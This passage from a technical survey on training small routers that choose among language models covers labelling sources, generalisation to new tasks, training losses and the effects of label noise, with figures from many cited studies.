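*SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) gives some evidence of this. In its system, JEV answers 16 questions about each query, such as how much reasoning it needs, and a small model uses the answers to predict which of 20 models will do best. On familiar kinds of query, uncertainty in JEV's answers predicted routing errors slightly better than a narrow margin between the top models did. But when Perifanis and colleagues applied an uncertainty cut-off set on familiar data to new domains, rejecting the 3%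 of queries above it raised accuracy only from 65.3% to 65.4%. They used the signal to reject queries, but a developer who used it to choose what to label would probably miss many of the new cases too. It is therefore worth spending part of the labelling budget on a random sample and part on prefixes that look unlike any labelled so far.

More examples won't fix every rare case. In LLMRouterBench, at most three of the 20 small models correctly answered 410 of the test queries (11.9%). Li and colleagues report that two of the best routers got only 24.6% and 23.2% of these queries right. That is better than choosing a model at random, which would succeed at most 15% of the time, but it still misses most of the possible gain. Some of the models' correct answers on these queries were probably luck, since each model answered each query only once.

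### Starting without any labels

A new system has no transcripts to label. In *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose BoundaryRouter for this situation. It decides whether a language model should answer a question directly or pass it to a much slower agent with tools.

They first ran both systems on 87 seed questions, 57 from MMLU (one per subject) and 30 from GAIA, a set of harder tasks for AI assistants. GPT-4o gave the direct answers, and the agent combined Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o. The memory stores each question with both answers and both response times, but not which answers were right. For each new question, the system retrieves the most similar seed questions, and a large model compares their stored answers and response times using a fixed rubric, then chooses between the two systems. For example, if both systems gave the same answer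 to a similar question, the direct answer was probably good enough.

Wang and colleagues report that BoundaryRouter took 60.6% less time than the agent and was 28.6% more accurate, in relative terms, than direct answers. These figures are averages over three test sets. One is the 87 seed questions themselves, so the router could look up the question it was answering, and another is the same questions reworded. With GPT-5 making the routing decisions, the routing score (an average of F1 scores, which combine precision and recall) was 0.83 on the seed questions, 0.81 on the reworded ones and 0.61 on new ones.

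The new questions are the fairest test, though they come from the same two sources. Direct answers were right on 56 of the 87 questions, and the agent was right on 76. BoundaryRouter got 67 right at an average of 92 seconds per question, compared with the agent's 232. Sending a random 38% of the questions to the agent would have taken about as long and got about 64 right, so the router's choices added about three correct answers. That gain came entirely from GAIA. On MMLU, the router got only one more question right than direct answers did and took nearly nine times as long.

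The memory itself did not reliably help on new questions. The table shows three large models' routing scores on those questions, with and without the memory.

| Model making the decision | No memory | Memory | Memory and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Only GPT-5 clearly benefited, and it started from a very low score. The paper's main results also give different figures for the full method than the table does, 0.61 for Gemini and 0.47 for Claude, so small differences in the table mean little. Wang and colleagues show that a developer can start routing with a few dozen runs and no labels, but 87 questions are too few to cover much. Each routing decision also needs a large model, which a small trained router is meant to avoid. The approach seems most useful as a stopgap while the developer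 collects real transcripts.

### New models and new prices

A routing label can become wrong when a model's cost changes, even if the task stays the same. In the earlier example at λ = 0.3, the cheap model scored 0.67 and the strong one 0.65. If the strong model's cost per task falls from $0.50 to $0.40, its score rises to 0.68 and it becomes the right choice.

The work this causes depends on what the developer stored. If they stored each model's result and token count, a price change requires only arithmetic. If they stored only the name of the winning tier, they have to run the models again or get new labels from the labeller. Perifanis and colleagues keep their description of each query separate from the predictions of how each model will do, so adding a model doesn't require new descriptions. The new model still has to run on enough queries for the router to learn what it can do.

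Adding a model is harder for agent steps, because the new model's output would also change the later prefixes. Yang and colleagues treat any change to the pool, the tiers or the program that runs the agent as a new version of their benchmark. They warn that a cheap, very capable model would make their labels out of date. If the new model joins the lowest tier, though, only 281 labels would need rechecking, because the 689 already in that tier can't go any lower. Removing a model is worse, because users of the public data can't tell which labels depend on its passes.

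### How much routers lose on new kinds of task

The measured losses range from almost nothing to more than the original gain from routing. *LLM Router* (2026) tests a fairly mild change. Routers trained on 4,722 science, technology and mathematics questions chose between nine models on 3,503 humanities and social science questions from the same exam set. They scored 0.4 to 5.7 points lower than the same routers trained on the full training set, though some of that loss may come from less training data. According to the paper, its own router, which lost 0.7 points, is not meant for very different queries or for models that were not in its training data.

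Router accuracy falls further when tasks differ more from the training data. Perifanis and colleagues held out whole datasets and then whole domains, such as mathematics or code. Their router's accuracy was 72.1% on familiar datasets, 67.0% on new datasets and 65.7% on new domains. The best single model scored 69.2%, so using it for every unfamiliar task would have been more accurate than routing, although a developer could not be certain in advance which model would do best.

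*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) compares routers on three tasks missing from their training data. Two routers trained on every model's results, RouterDC and GraphRouter, averaged 44.6% and 52.5%, while always using the largest model scored 64.5%. On one of the three tasks, both did worse than the smallest model alone. The paper's own router, BARP, averaged 66.1%, although it was trained only on the results of the models it chose. Training on every model's results therefore does not guarantee that a router will work well on new tasks.

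RouterArena is a broader test, in which Lu and colleagues trained each academic router on its original data and then tested it on 44 categories. Two routers cut costs by about 35% compared with the strongest model in their pools and lost less than 2% in accuracy. Another matched its strongest model's accuracy but cost nearly four times as much. Rewording a query or adding typos often changed a router's choice. There are no scores on the routers' original domains, so the test doesn't show how much worse they did on the 44 categories. None of these studies measures how much performance a router loses on a language missing from its training data.

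Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, studied why routers fail on new tasks. Many routers convert a query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and rely on results from nearby training queries. On familiar tasks, more than 95% of a query's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own task family, such as grade-school mathematics or coding problems. When Torti and colleagues removed that family from training, about 80% of the neighbours came from a single other family, which was rarely the best guide for choosing a model. The router's average utility was then 0.6615 on one benchmark and 0.7529 on another, slightly below the 0.6618 and 0.7575 from always using the best single model.

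Results improved when the team replaced the embedding with the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it read the query. The same nearest-neighbour method then scored 0.7007 and 0.7731. This seems to be partly because the Qwen representation matched multiple-choice questions with other multiple-choice questions far more often, even when the subject was different. Keeping the original embedding but allowing only neighbours with the same answer format recovered most of the gain on the first benchmark and about a quarter on the second. This suggests grouping transcripts by the form of the output as well as by topic when deciding which to label.

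When cost was ignored, none of the routers that Torti and colleagues tested, including the improved ones, beat the best single model on an unfamiliar task family. Their gains came from saving money, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would do better to send unfamiliar work to the strongest model until there are labels for it.

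## Training the small router on the labels

A developer with labels must still choose what the router takes as input, what it predicts and how training penalises its mistakes. Public systems differ in all three choices and in the source of their labels, so it is hard to tell how much any one choice matters.

### What the router reads

The simplest input is the text of the request, but even that may be too long for the router. Switchcraft's router reads at most 512 tokens, and the median conversation in its data has about 800. Agarwal and colleagues therefore fill the space in order of importance. The latest user message goes in first, followed by the names and parameters of the available tools, then earlier messages, newest first. They also add the length of the text, the number of tools and the number of turns. When they instead cut the conversation off at 512 tokens, accuracy fell by 1.7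 points and the chosen models cost 21% more. The cut removed the latest user message from about half of the examples.

A router for agent steps can also read the prefix. Another possible input is a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads the request. *LLM Router* compresses activations from the upper half of an open model's layers to between 50 and 300 numbers, then uses them to predict whether another model, which may be closed, will answer correctly.

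Activations help most when difficulty depends on what the particular model knows. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of language models that run locally, compares activations with a text classifier that reads only the question. It reports AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The text classifier scored 0.74 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but only 0.53 on the medical questions in MedQA. Activations did better on every task.

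Activations recorded after the model has answered are even more informative, but by then the developer has paid for the answer. In one HARISSA test, answering with every model size and keeping the most promising answer gave 89.7% accuracy in 66 seconds, while choosing a size beforehand gave 77.3% in about 10 seconds. Correctness is also harder to infer from activations when the input includes images, and *ReLope* (2026) adapts a copy of one of the model's layers to make up for this.

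### What the router predicts

If the label is a single tier y, the router assigns a probability q_k(x) to each tier k, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = −log q_y(x)

A router that assigns the correct tier a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.22, and one that assigns it 10% has a loss of 2.30. The label contains only the best tier, so the router can't learn from it whether another tier would have done nearly as well.

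A router can instead predict which of two models will give the better response. If P(x) is the predicted chance that the strong model's response to input x is better, the loss is −log P(x) when the strong model won and −log(1 − P(x)) when the weak one did. The developer then picks a threshold and uses the strong model whenever P(x) is above it. This works for choosing between two models, but a response can lose a comparison and still be good enough.

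The most flexible option is to predict each model's chance of success separately. The label y_m is 1 if model m succeeded and 0 if it failed, and the loss is binary cross-entropy, summed over the pool:

L = −Σ_m [y_m log p_m(x) + (1 − y_m) log(1 − p_m(x))]

The decision rule uses these probabilities, so a developer can change the rule without retraining. The May 2026 version of the Switchcraft paper reports results for two rules on a test set of 12,282 queries. Picking the cheapest model with at least a 50% predicted chance gave 81.9% accuracy for $0.73 per thousand queries, averaged over 20 training runs. When the same routers picked the model with almost exactly the highest chance, accuracy was 85.2% and the cost was $4.17. GPT-5.3-chat, the most accurate single model, scored 82.3% for $4.31.

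The target y_m can also be a fraction. Agarwal and colleagues ran eight models 20 times per query on part of their data and trained a router on each model's share of correct runs. Only 10–22% of each model's queries had a share between 0 and 1. The router scored 82.3% on 1,224 test queries, but they did not train a router on single-run labels from the same data, so it is unclear whether the extra runs helped.

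Some developers add reinforcement learning, in which the router makes choices and training favours those that earn a higher reward. *Ares* (2026) does this for a router that sets how much an agent reasons before each step. The router first learns from step labels, then from a reward based on the outcome and how much reasoning the agent used.

### RouteLLM's added labels

The best-known test of adding model judgements to a router's training data is RouteLLM. Ong and colleagues started with about 65,000 usable human votes and trained four kinds of router to choose between GPT-4 and the cheaper Mixtral 8x7B:

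- **Similarity-weighted ranking** needs no training. For each new query, it gives past votes on similar queries more weight and estimates each model's strength from them.
- **Matrix factorisation** learns a list of numbers for each model and uses it to score how well the model suits a query. The difference between two models' scores gives the chance that one beats the other.
- **BERT** is a small language model with a classifier on top.
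- **Llama 3 8B** is a much larger language model, fine-tuned to output the predicted result.

The routers learned only from the query and the winner, not from the responses. The team then added either about 120,000 GPT-4 judgements of responses to mostly general chat queries, or labels for about 1,500 MMLU questions based on whether each model's answer matched the answer key.

They measured how much of the quality gap between the two models a router recovers:

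(r − r_weak) / (r_strong − r_weak)

Here r is the router's average score. The table shows this figure averaged over budgets from no GPT-4 calls to all GPT-4 calls. Random routing scores about 0.5.

| Router | MT Bench, votes only | MT Bench, with GPT-4 labels | GSM8K, votes only | GSM8K, with GPT-4 labels | MMLU, votes only | MMLU, with answer-key labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
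| Matrix factorisation | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| BERT | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Adding the labels improved every router on every test. The gains were largest on MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, but they are the least convincing because a language model also grades the responses there. A router could improve partly by learning what such judges score highly. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, so the smaller gains there are better evidence that GPT-4's judgements contained real information about difficulty.

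The 1,500 answer-key labels improved MMLU results by about 0.09 on average, nearly as much as the 120,000 GPT-4 labels improved GSM8K results. The answer-key questions came from MMLU itself, so this doesn't show that one answer-key label is worth 80 GPT-4 labels. Ong and colleagues measured how closely each test question resembled its nearest training example, on a scale where 1 is identical. Adding the labels raised the average from 0.48 to 0.57 for MMLU, but only from 0.49 to 0.53 for GSM8K. Better coverage could explain the whole difference in improvement per label.

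The savings also depended on how close the two models' scores were. With the added labels, matrix factorisation recovered half the MT Bench gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 while sending 13% of queries to GPT-4, compared with 49% for random routing. That meant scoring 8.8 against GPT-4's 9.3, which implies that Mixtral alone scored about 8.3. On MMLU, recovering 80% of the gap reduced GPT-4 calls by only about 12% relative to random routing.

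### Scores instead of yes-or-no labels

In *Building an LLM Router for High-Quality and Cost-Effective Responses*, Almahairi (2024), one of RouteLLM's developers, explains how the labels for its Llama router changed. In early experiments at Anyscale, a company that sells computing software for AI, a yes-or-no label for whether Mixtral would suffice gave too little signal to train a good router. A GPT-4 score from 1 to 5 for each Mixtral answer replaced it. The router learns to predict this score from the query alone, and sends the query to Mixtral if it predicts a 4 or 5. The change seems reasonable, since a yes-or-no label treats a mediocre answer and a useless one alike, but Almahairi gives no figures for the improvement.

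GPT-4 scored each Mixtral answer by comparing it with GPT-4's own answer, which Almahairi assumed always deserved a 5. In one of the few examples in the tutorial, GPT-4's reference answer to a question about the longest word in a sentence is "Yes". Mixtral's answer begins with "No" and still gets a 5, so either the reference or the score must be wrong.

Most Mixtral answers scored 4 or 5, so Almahairi balanced the data, cutting 109,101 examples to 29,504 with equal numbers labeled for each model. If the balancing only discarded surplus examples, about 13.5% of the original queries needed GPT-4. Balancing helps a classifier learn the rarer label but inflates that label's predicted probability. To correct this, a developer can multiply the predicted odds by 13.5/86.5, or about 0.16. A prediction of 80% that a query needs GPT-4 then becomes about 38%. Without the correction, a router that weighs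 probabilities against costs will spend too much on GPT-4.

### Learning from the start of a run

Developers of more recent routers have often used checked outcomes instead of opinions as labels. SWE-Router (Son et al., July 2026) trains its escalation router on test results with a cross-entropy loss. Each finished run gives several training examples, one at the start and one after each of the first four turns, all with the same label. Only the cheap model has to run on the training tasks, and 1,755 DeepSeek-v3.2 runs cost about $86, or five cents each. However, the router treats the strong model's chance of success as constant, so it also escalates tasks that neither model can do.

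Son and colleagues prove that an ideal router that has read the first turns does at least as well, on average, as an ideal router that has read only the task. Suppose half of a set of similar bug reports need quick fixes, on which the cheap model is ahead by 0.3 after costs, and the other half need rewrites, on which the strong model is ahead by 0.3. From the reports alone, the models look equally good. If the first turns reveal which kind of work each bug needs, the router gains an average of 0.15 per task.

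They add that the improvement is strict whenever the turns are informative about the difference between the models. That is slightly too strong, because the information also has to change the router's choice. If the cheap model is ahead by 0.2 and the turns move that estimate to 0.1 or 0.3, the router picks the cheap model either way. The theorem also assumes true probabilities and leaves out the cost of the extra turns.

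Reading four turns also raised the routing score when GPT-5 mini was the cheap model, from 0.549 to 0.709. For DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench, the gain was from 0.627 to 0.780. The chance level for this score is probably 0.5, although Son and colleagues describe a score of 0 as equivalent to mixing the models at random. The score is the area under a curve, and random mixing gives a straight line with an area of 0.5. Some of their baselines predicted success about as well as guessing and scored between 0.37 and 0.48.

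The test had only 100 tasks. On the full set of 500, Gemini's solve rate was eight percentage points higher than DeepSeek's, so the two ends of the scale are about eight tasks apart on the test. A gain of 0.153 therefore amounts to little more than one extra solved task at a given cost. The training data also included the other 400 SWE-bench tasks. On a second test set, drawn from code repositories new to the router, reading the turns made almost no difference with DeepSeek and made the router worse with GPT-5 mini.

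The most useful finding may be that better classification did not mean better routing. With DeepSeek, the router that read two turns routed much better than the one that read only the task, even though its AUROC was slightly lower (0.605 versus 0.620). Some of this could be noise, but another likely reason is that AUROC measures only how well a router predicts the cheap model's failures, and escalating a failure helps only if the strong model succeeds. A developer should therefore choose between routers by the success rate they achieve at a given cost.

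### Checking tool calls and plans

Microsoft's Switchcraft gets its labels from structural checks, which compare a tool call's function name and arguments with those of a reference call, without executing the tool call. The router scored 82.9% on the May 2026 test set, about the same as GPT-5.3-chat, at 84% lower cost. That score came from the best of 20 training runs, which averaged 81.9%. Each run split the data differently, and the same split gave the best score for all three router models the team tried, so part of the variation between runs probably reflects easier test queries in some splits.

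Agarwal and colleagues first considered having a strong language model label the calls, but rejected this because the model was expensive, inconsistent, and often passed calls with subtly wrong values. For example, a stock order for 1,500 shares looks much like one for 150. They report no error rate for the model and no results for a router trained on its labels.

With an earlier pool of models, a router of the same design trained mainly on 64 public chat datasets scored 77.5% on tool calls, compared with 82.7% for the one trained on tool calls. The two routers had similar costs.

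Most decisions in an agent's run have no reference answer, although a tool call can have one. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) doesn't rely on reference answers and keeps every decision from runs that ended well for training. Its system translates a written planning problem into PDDL, a formal language for planning software, then repairs the translation step by step. At each step, an orchestrator picks one of 21 repair routines. Training it is much like training a router, except that it chooses among routines instead of language models.

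GPT-5-mini made the original choices, and the team kept only runs whose final plan passed a validator. They expanded about 200 of these runs to 5,000 by rewording the problems and renaming objects. A frontier model then rated the runs, and the team dropped those with incoherent steps. This left about 2,000 runs and 12,000 to 15,000 decisions. They trained Llama 3 8B to output the number of the chosen routine, using cross-entropy loss on that single token.

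The student solved 94.9% of problems on PlanBench, a planning benchmark, compared with 91.6% for GPT-5-mini and 97.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Orchestration cost $0.004 per problem, compared with about $0.18 for GPT-5-mini. The student can beat its teacher because it learns only from the teacher's successes. However, about a third of the student's decisions came from fixed rules, and the GPT-5-mini system had none, so some of the gain may come from the rules.

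Mangannavar and colleagues call each decision in an accepted run "demonstrably correct", but a run can succeed despite a wasted repair, which then becomes a training example. They also call the filtering essential, but their main experiments don't include a student trained on unfiltered runs. The validator also checks the plan against PDDL that the system itself wrote. If the system leaves out one person's busy hours when scheduling a meeting, a plan that ignores those hours will pass. The reported success rates rely on the same check, so that plan would count as a success.

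### Three runs per model

Becker and Garg (2026) describe a more expensive experiment in *Training an Agentic Router for Optimal Cost-Performance on SWE Tasks*, Applied Compute's report on its own router. They ran Nemotron 3 Ultra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 three times each on SWE-bench tasks and tested every patch. Each task's label was the model with the highest pass rate, or the cheapest of those that tied. The runs for each label cost about $8 at their approximate prices.

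Over 497 tasks, Opus passed 83.4% of the time, GPT-5.5 77.6% and Nemotron 71.0%. Routing each task to its labeled model would have given a pass rate of 89.0%, but the winner's curse inflates that figure because the same runs determined both the labels and the score. Even with three runs each, if Nemotron and Opus both have an 80% chance of passing a task, the label will go to Opus about 29% of the time.

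The router was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which at 35 billion parameters is large for a router. It could search the code with read-only commands before choosing a model, and it did better than a version that could not. Its prompt also contained advice drawn from past runs. An agent read a sample of tasks and transcripts and suggested patterns, and the company kept those that recurred across repositories, had a large enough effect and were visible before the run. For example, the advice was to consider Opus for a complaint about inconsistent behaviour only if the function or variable involved appears in more than two files. Long bug reports and error traces were poor guides to which model to choose. Becker and Garg say the advice came only from training tasks, but some of their supporting counts cover all 497 tasks, so the test tasks may have influenced it.

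About three-quarters of the labels were Nemotron, so the company repeated examples of the rarer labels until all three were equally common, to keep the router from always predicting the majority label. This also repeats some noise, since GPT-5.5 was the sole winner on only 22 tasks and won 18 of those by a single run.

The company trained the router with reinforcement learning. For each task, the router chose eight times, and training favoured choices that scored above the average. A choice scored 1 if it matched the label and 0 if it named another model. The company tried giving half credit for a model that tied with the best one, but the router collapsed to choosing Opus. If each model is the label for a third of the examples, and Opus ties on 80% of those where it isn't the label, always choosing Opus scores 0.33 on average without half credit and 0.60 with it. Half credit therefore leaves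 much less to gain from telling the tasks apart.

Strict rewards can also give the router no credit for a successful choice. In one Django task, the router chose Opus and the patch passed, but it earned nothing because Nemotron had also passed and was cheaper. A reward based on success minus cost would penalise that choice only for the extra money.

The trained router passed about 76% of held-out tasks, roughly the same as GPT-5.5, and cost 25% less. Opus is the better comparison, however. Nemotron cost about $0.39 per task, GPT-5.5 and Opus each cost about three times that, and the router cost about $0.88. For the same $0.88, a developer could send a random 63% of tasks to Opus and the rest to Nemotron. If both models do as well on the held-out tasks as on all 497, that would pass about 79%, so by these rough figures the router's choices were no better than random assignment at the same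 cost.

Becker and Garg also point out that training brought the router's mix of models closer to the mix in the labels. But a router that assigned models at random in the right proportions would match that mix perfectly.

They also gave the routing task to GPT-5.5, Opus and Nemotron, and none of them beat the trained router. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that a prompted language model was not meaningfully more accurate than their small router and was at least 100 times slower. These results favour training a router over prompting a large model before every task, but they provide little evidence about how well frontier models work as labellers.

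### Judge labels against execution labels

None of these studies trained the same router on the same examples twice, once with judge labels and once with execution labels. RouteLLM's GSM8K results show that judge labels can be better than human votes alone when those votes come from other kinds of task, but not how a router would have done with the same number of checked answers. The routers trained on checked outcomes also differ in their tasks, inputs and model pools, so their scores can't show which kind of label trains a better router.

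The two kinds of label often cover different tasks as well. In *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026), a checking model compares answers with a known solution where one exists, and GPT-5 scores the open-ended responses. If a router did better on the first group, either the tasks or the labels could be the reason. Garg and Sagtani recommend using answer keys where available. This is sensible given the judge errors they found, but they did not retrain a router to measure the benefit.

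The design of the router can matter as much as the labels. *RouterWorld* reports that, on agent tasks with the same judge labels, one router ended up always choosing the same model and was right 68% of the time, while another was right 78% of the time. A small number of execution labels can also work. Yang and colleagues trained a simple router on 970 step labels.

A fair comparison would train identical routers on each kind of label, with the same labeling budget rather than the same number of examples, and score both by execution on new tasks. Applied Compute's runs cost roughly $4,000 for 497 labels. RIVO's GPT-4.1 labels cost six cents each, so the same money would buy about 68,000 of these judge labels. The larger set might well produce the better router if the judge's errors were mostly random, but probably not if they were systematic.

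## Which labeller errors the small model copies

Random labelling errors tend to cancel out, but they still distort the probabilities that a router compares with costs. If the labeller errs mostly in one direction, the router may never choose the strong model, however many labels it is trained on.

### Kinds of label noise

Researchers call wrong labels "noise" and classify it by what affects the chance of an error. With random noise, every label is equally likely to be wrong. With class-dependent noise, the chance depends on the correct label, as when a labeller often marks hard steps as easy but rarely marks easy steps as hard. With content-dependent noise, the chance depends on what the prefix contains, such as a long error message or an unusual programming language. The last two kinds are systematic in the sense used so far.

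*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) divides errors differently. It calls an error systematic if it comes from ambiguity in the task and random if it comes from the annotator, so even a consistent bias in a badly tuned model would count as random.

### Random flips and the decision threshold

Suppose each label says either "cheap suffices" or "needs strong", and let p be the true chance that the cheap model suffices for a given kind of step. If a share r of the labels flip at random, "cheap suffices" appears correctly on p(1 − r) of these steps and wrongly on (1 − p)r of them. The total share is

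q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = r + (1 − 2r)p

Given enough data, a student trained with cross-entropy predicts q instead of p. At r = 0.1, q = 0.1 + 0.8p. Random errors cancel out only in the sense that a router that picks the more likely label makes the same choices as it would with clean labels, because q is still 50% when p is 50%.

A router that weighs success against cost often needs a threshold other than 50%. Suppose it should use the cheap model when that model's true chance of success, p, is above 80%. With 10% of the labels flipped, the router learns to predict 0.1 + 0.8p, which exceeds 0.8 only if p exceeds 87.5%, so it unnecessarily escalates every step where p is between 80% and 87.5%. With a 90% threshold it would never use the cheap model, because its prediction can't go above 0.9. With a threshold below 50%, it uses the cheap model too often. If the cheap model is worth trying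 at a 20% chance of success, the router will try it at 12.5%.

More labels don't correct this. A developer who knows r can recover the true probability as p = (q − r) / (1 − 2r), or lower the 80% threshold to 74%.

Random flips also make each label less informative. At an error rate of r, they multiply the measured difference between two kinds of step by 1 − 2r. The number of examples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so a developer needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2r)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

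### Errors in one direction

Now let s be the true chance that a step needs the strong model. Suppose the labeller marks such steps "strong" with probability a and marks other steps "strong" with probability b. The share of steps with that label is

q = as + b(1 − s)

If the labeller marks only 5% of the steps that need the strong model and never marks any others, a is 0.05 and b is 0, so q = 0.05s. Even when a step certainly needs the strong model, 95% of the labels for steps like it are wrong. A student that fits these labels never predicts "strong" at a 50% threshold, and more data only makes it more confident. The problem is easy to miss because every "strong" label is correct. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this pattern when it flagged 7 of 147 top-tier steps, although it was acting as a router, not a labeller.

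In principle, the developer can still use these labels. Because q rises with s, the student can rank steps correctly, and a threshold of 2.5% on q corresponds to 50% on s. But if 15% of steps need the strong model, only about 75 of 10,000 labelled steps will be marked "strong", which gives the student little to learn from.

This repair also assumes that the labeller catches a random sample of the hard steps. Suppose debugging steps and design steps each need the strong model 60% of the time, and the labeller catches half of the hard debugging steps but none of the hard design steps. The student then learns a probability of 30% for debugging and 0% for design. A single threshold can't correct for this false difference, and more labels from the same labeller will repeat it, so the developer needs other evidence about design steps.

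### Training on deliberately wrong labels

The closest public test of these predictions is *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026). Khan and Misri trained Laya, a 395-million-parameter model. Laya reads a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each option a probability. Qwen3.8-27B wrote 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test examples. The same model then answered each question without seeing the intended answer, and Khan and Misri kept only the examples where the two answers matched.

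Khan and Misri then replaced some of the training labels. In the random condition, the new label could be any other option. In the "confusable" condition, it was the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one. They trained a simple classifier, based on counts of words and letter sequences, on the same labels.

| Labels replaced | Laya's accuracy | Simple classifier's accuracy | Laya's average confidence |
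|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 85.9% | 93.5% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 79.1% | 71.2% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 66.4% | 53.8% |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | 75.8% | 72.2% |

Replacing 10% of the labels at random made no detectable difference to Laya's accuracy, although a loss of up to 1.7 points is within the uncertainty. When 20% of the labels were wrong, confusable errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as random ones. This is expected because, on a question with twelve options, random errors give each wrong option less than 2% of the labels, while confusable errors give 20% to a single wrong option.

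Based on a curve fitted to the clean runs, the full set with 20% random errors was equivalent to about 1,098 clean examples, 2.6 times fewer than it contained. This is close to the factor of 2.8 from the formula, though the formula is for two labels and most of these questions had more. With confusable errors, the full set was equivalent to about 455 clean examples. Random errors at the 20% rate also did more harm with less data, lowering the score by 5.6 points with half the examples and by 3.4 points with the full set. Each noisy result comes from a single training run, so these ratios are rough.

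Laya's confidence fell much faster than its accuracy. Multiplying the clean model's average confidence by the share of labels left intact gives 84%, 75% and 56% for the three random conditions, slightly above the observed figures. The training program also contributed to the fall, because it adjusts the model's confidence on held-back training data whose labels were corrupted too. A router trained this way would escalate too often, even at an error rate that leaves its accuracy unchanged.

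Real labellers probably make a mixture of random and confusable errors. A model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 16 of its 33 disagreements on questions with named options, it picked the confusable option. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given about nine. Khan and Misri estimate that errors at this rate lower the small model's score by between 0.1 and 1.3 points.

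However, the same model wrote the training and test labels. If it consistently mislabels a kind of ticket, the student's measured accuracy rises when it copies the mistake. The experiment therefore measures the harm from the errors that Khan and Misri added, but not from most of the labeller's own errors.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, used a dataset of 3,224 answers that language models gave to questions about a source text, with human-verified labels for whether the source supports each answer. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to detect unsupported answers, using either the human-verified labels or one of four noisy versions. One noisy version came from a commercial language model whose verdicts were right 74.9% of the time. The other three each had 15% errors. In the first, the errors came from particular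 annotators who had disagreed with the final label; in the second, from scattered disagreements among all annotators; and in the third, from random flips.

| Training labels | F1 on clean test labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-verified | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Language model judge | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| Particular dissenting annotators | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Scattered dissenting labels | 0.632 | 68.4% |
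| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |

All four kinds of noise lowered F1 by two or three points. The paper's introduction singles out content-dependent noise as significantly harmful, but the results section reports no significant difference between the kinds. The accuracy results fit the introduction better, since every kind except random flips lowered accuracy.

The design also makes random noise look less harmful than it would be in use, because Chen and colleagues set each detector's threshold to maximise F1 on the test set. As the derivation shows, random flips move all the probabilities towards 50% without changing their order, so a well-chosen threshold corrects for them. A developer who sets the router's threshold from prices does not get this correction. The detectors were also weak to begin with, which left little room for noise to make them worse. Even with human-verified labels, the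 fine-tuned model did worse than prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached an F1 of 0.694.

Evidence from other text tasks gives more reason to worry about systematic errors. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which BERT handled randomly flipped labels well but errors from automatic labelling poorly. Khan and Misri cite NoiseBench, a test of finding names in text, in which real labelling errors did considerably more harm than simulated ones.

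### When the student beats its labeller

Training removes the labeller's inconsistency, which helps where the labeller is usually right and hurts where it is usually wrong. For example, if the labeller's answers vary across a group of similar steps, the small model may learn to give the most common answer on all of them. It would then be right on every step if the labeller was wrong 30% of the time, but wrong on every step if the labeller was wrong 70% of the time.

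Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, seems to have found both effects. For each open shift at a home-care agency, GPT-5.4-nano decides which caregivers to contact. Wang fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 11,621 of GPT-5.4-nano's recorded decisions. A professional scheduler then judged 192 cases without knowing which model made each decision. Where the two models disagreed, the scheduler sided with Qwen3 48 times and with GPT-5.4-nano 29 times. When the results were reweighted to represent all the test cases, Qwen3 was right 88.8% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 86.6%.

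However, the student wrongly approved more of the caregivers whom the scheduler would have left out (27.3%, compared with 19.9% for the labeller), although it wrongly rejected fewer of those the scheduler would have contacted (2.4%, compared with 9.8%). In a router, the equivalent would be more hard steps sent to a cheap model and fewer needless escalations, which can be a bad trade-off even if overall accuracy rises.

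Wang attributes the improvement partly to label noise, because GPT-5.4-nano repeated its decision in only 72.7% of 150 cases. But the student matched 91.3% of the recorded decisions, which is too high for labels that noisy. A model that gives its usual answer 83.7% of the time gives the same answer twice in 0.837² + 0.163², or 72.7%, of cases. If the recorded decisions varied as much as the repeats, a student could match at most about 84% of them on average. Even if self-agreement were 79%, the top of its uncertainty range, the limit would be about 88%.

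A likely explanation is that Wang removed recorded rejections that cited no hard conflict, which would have left cleaner labels than the labeller normally produces. Removing only rejections also tilts the labels towards approval and may have caused some of the student's leniency. The results depend on one scheduler's opinion, and the labeller was a small model, not a frontier one.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

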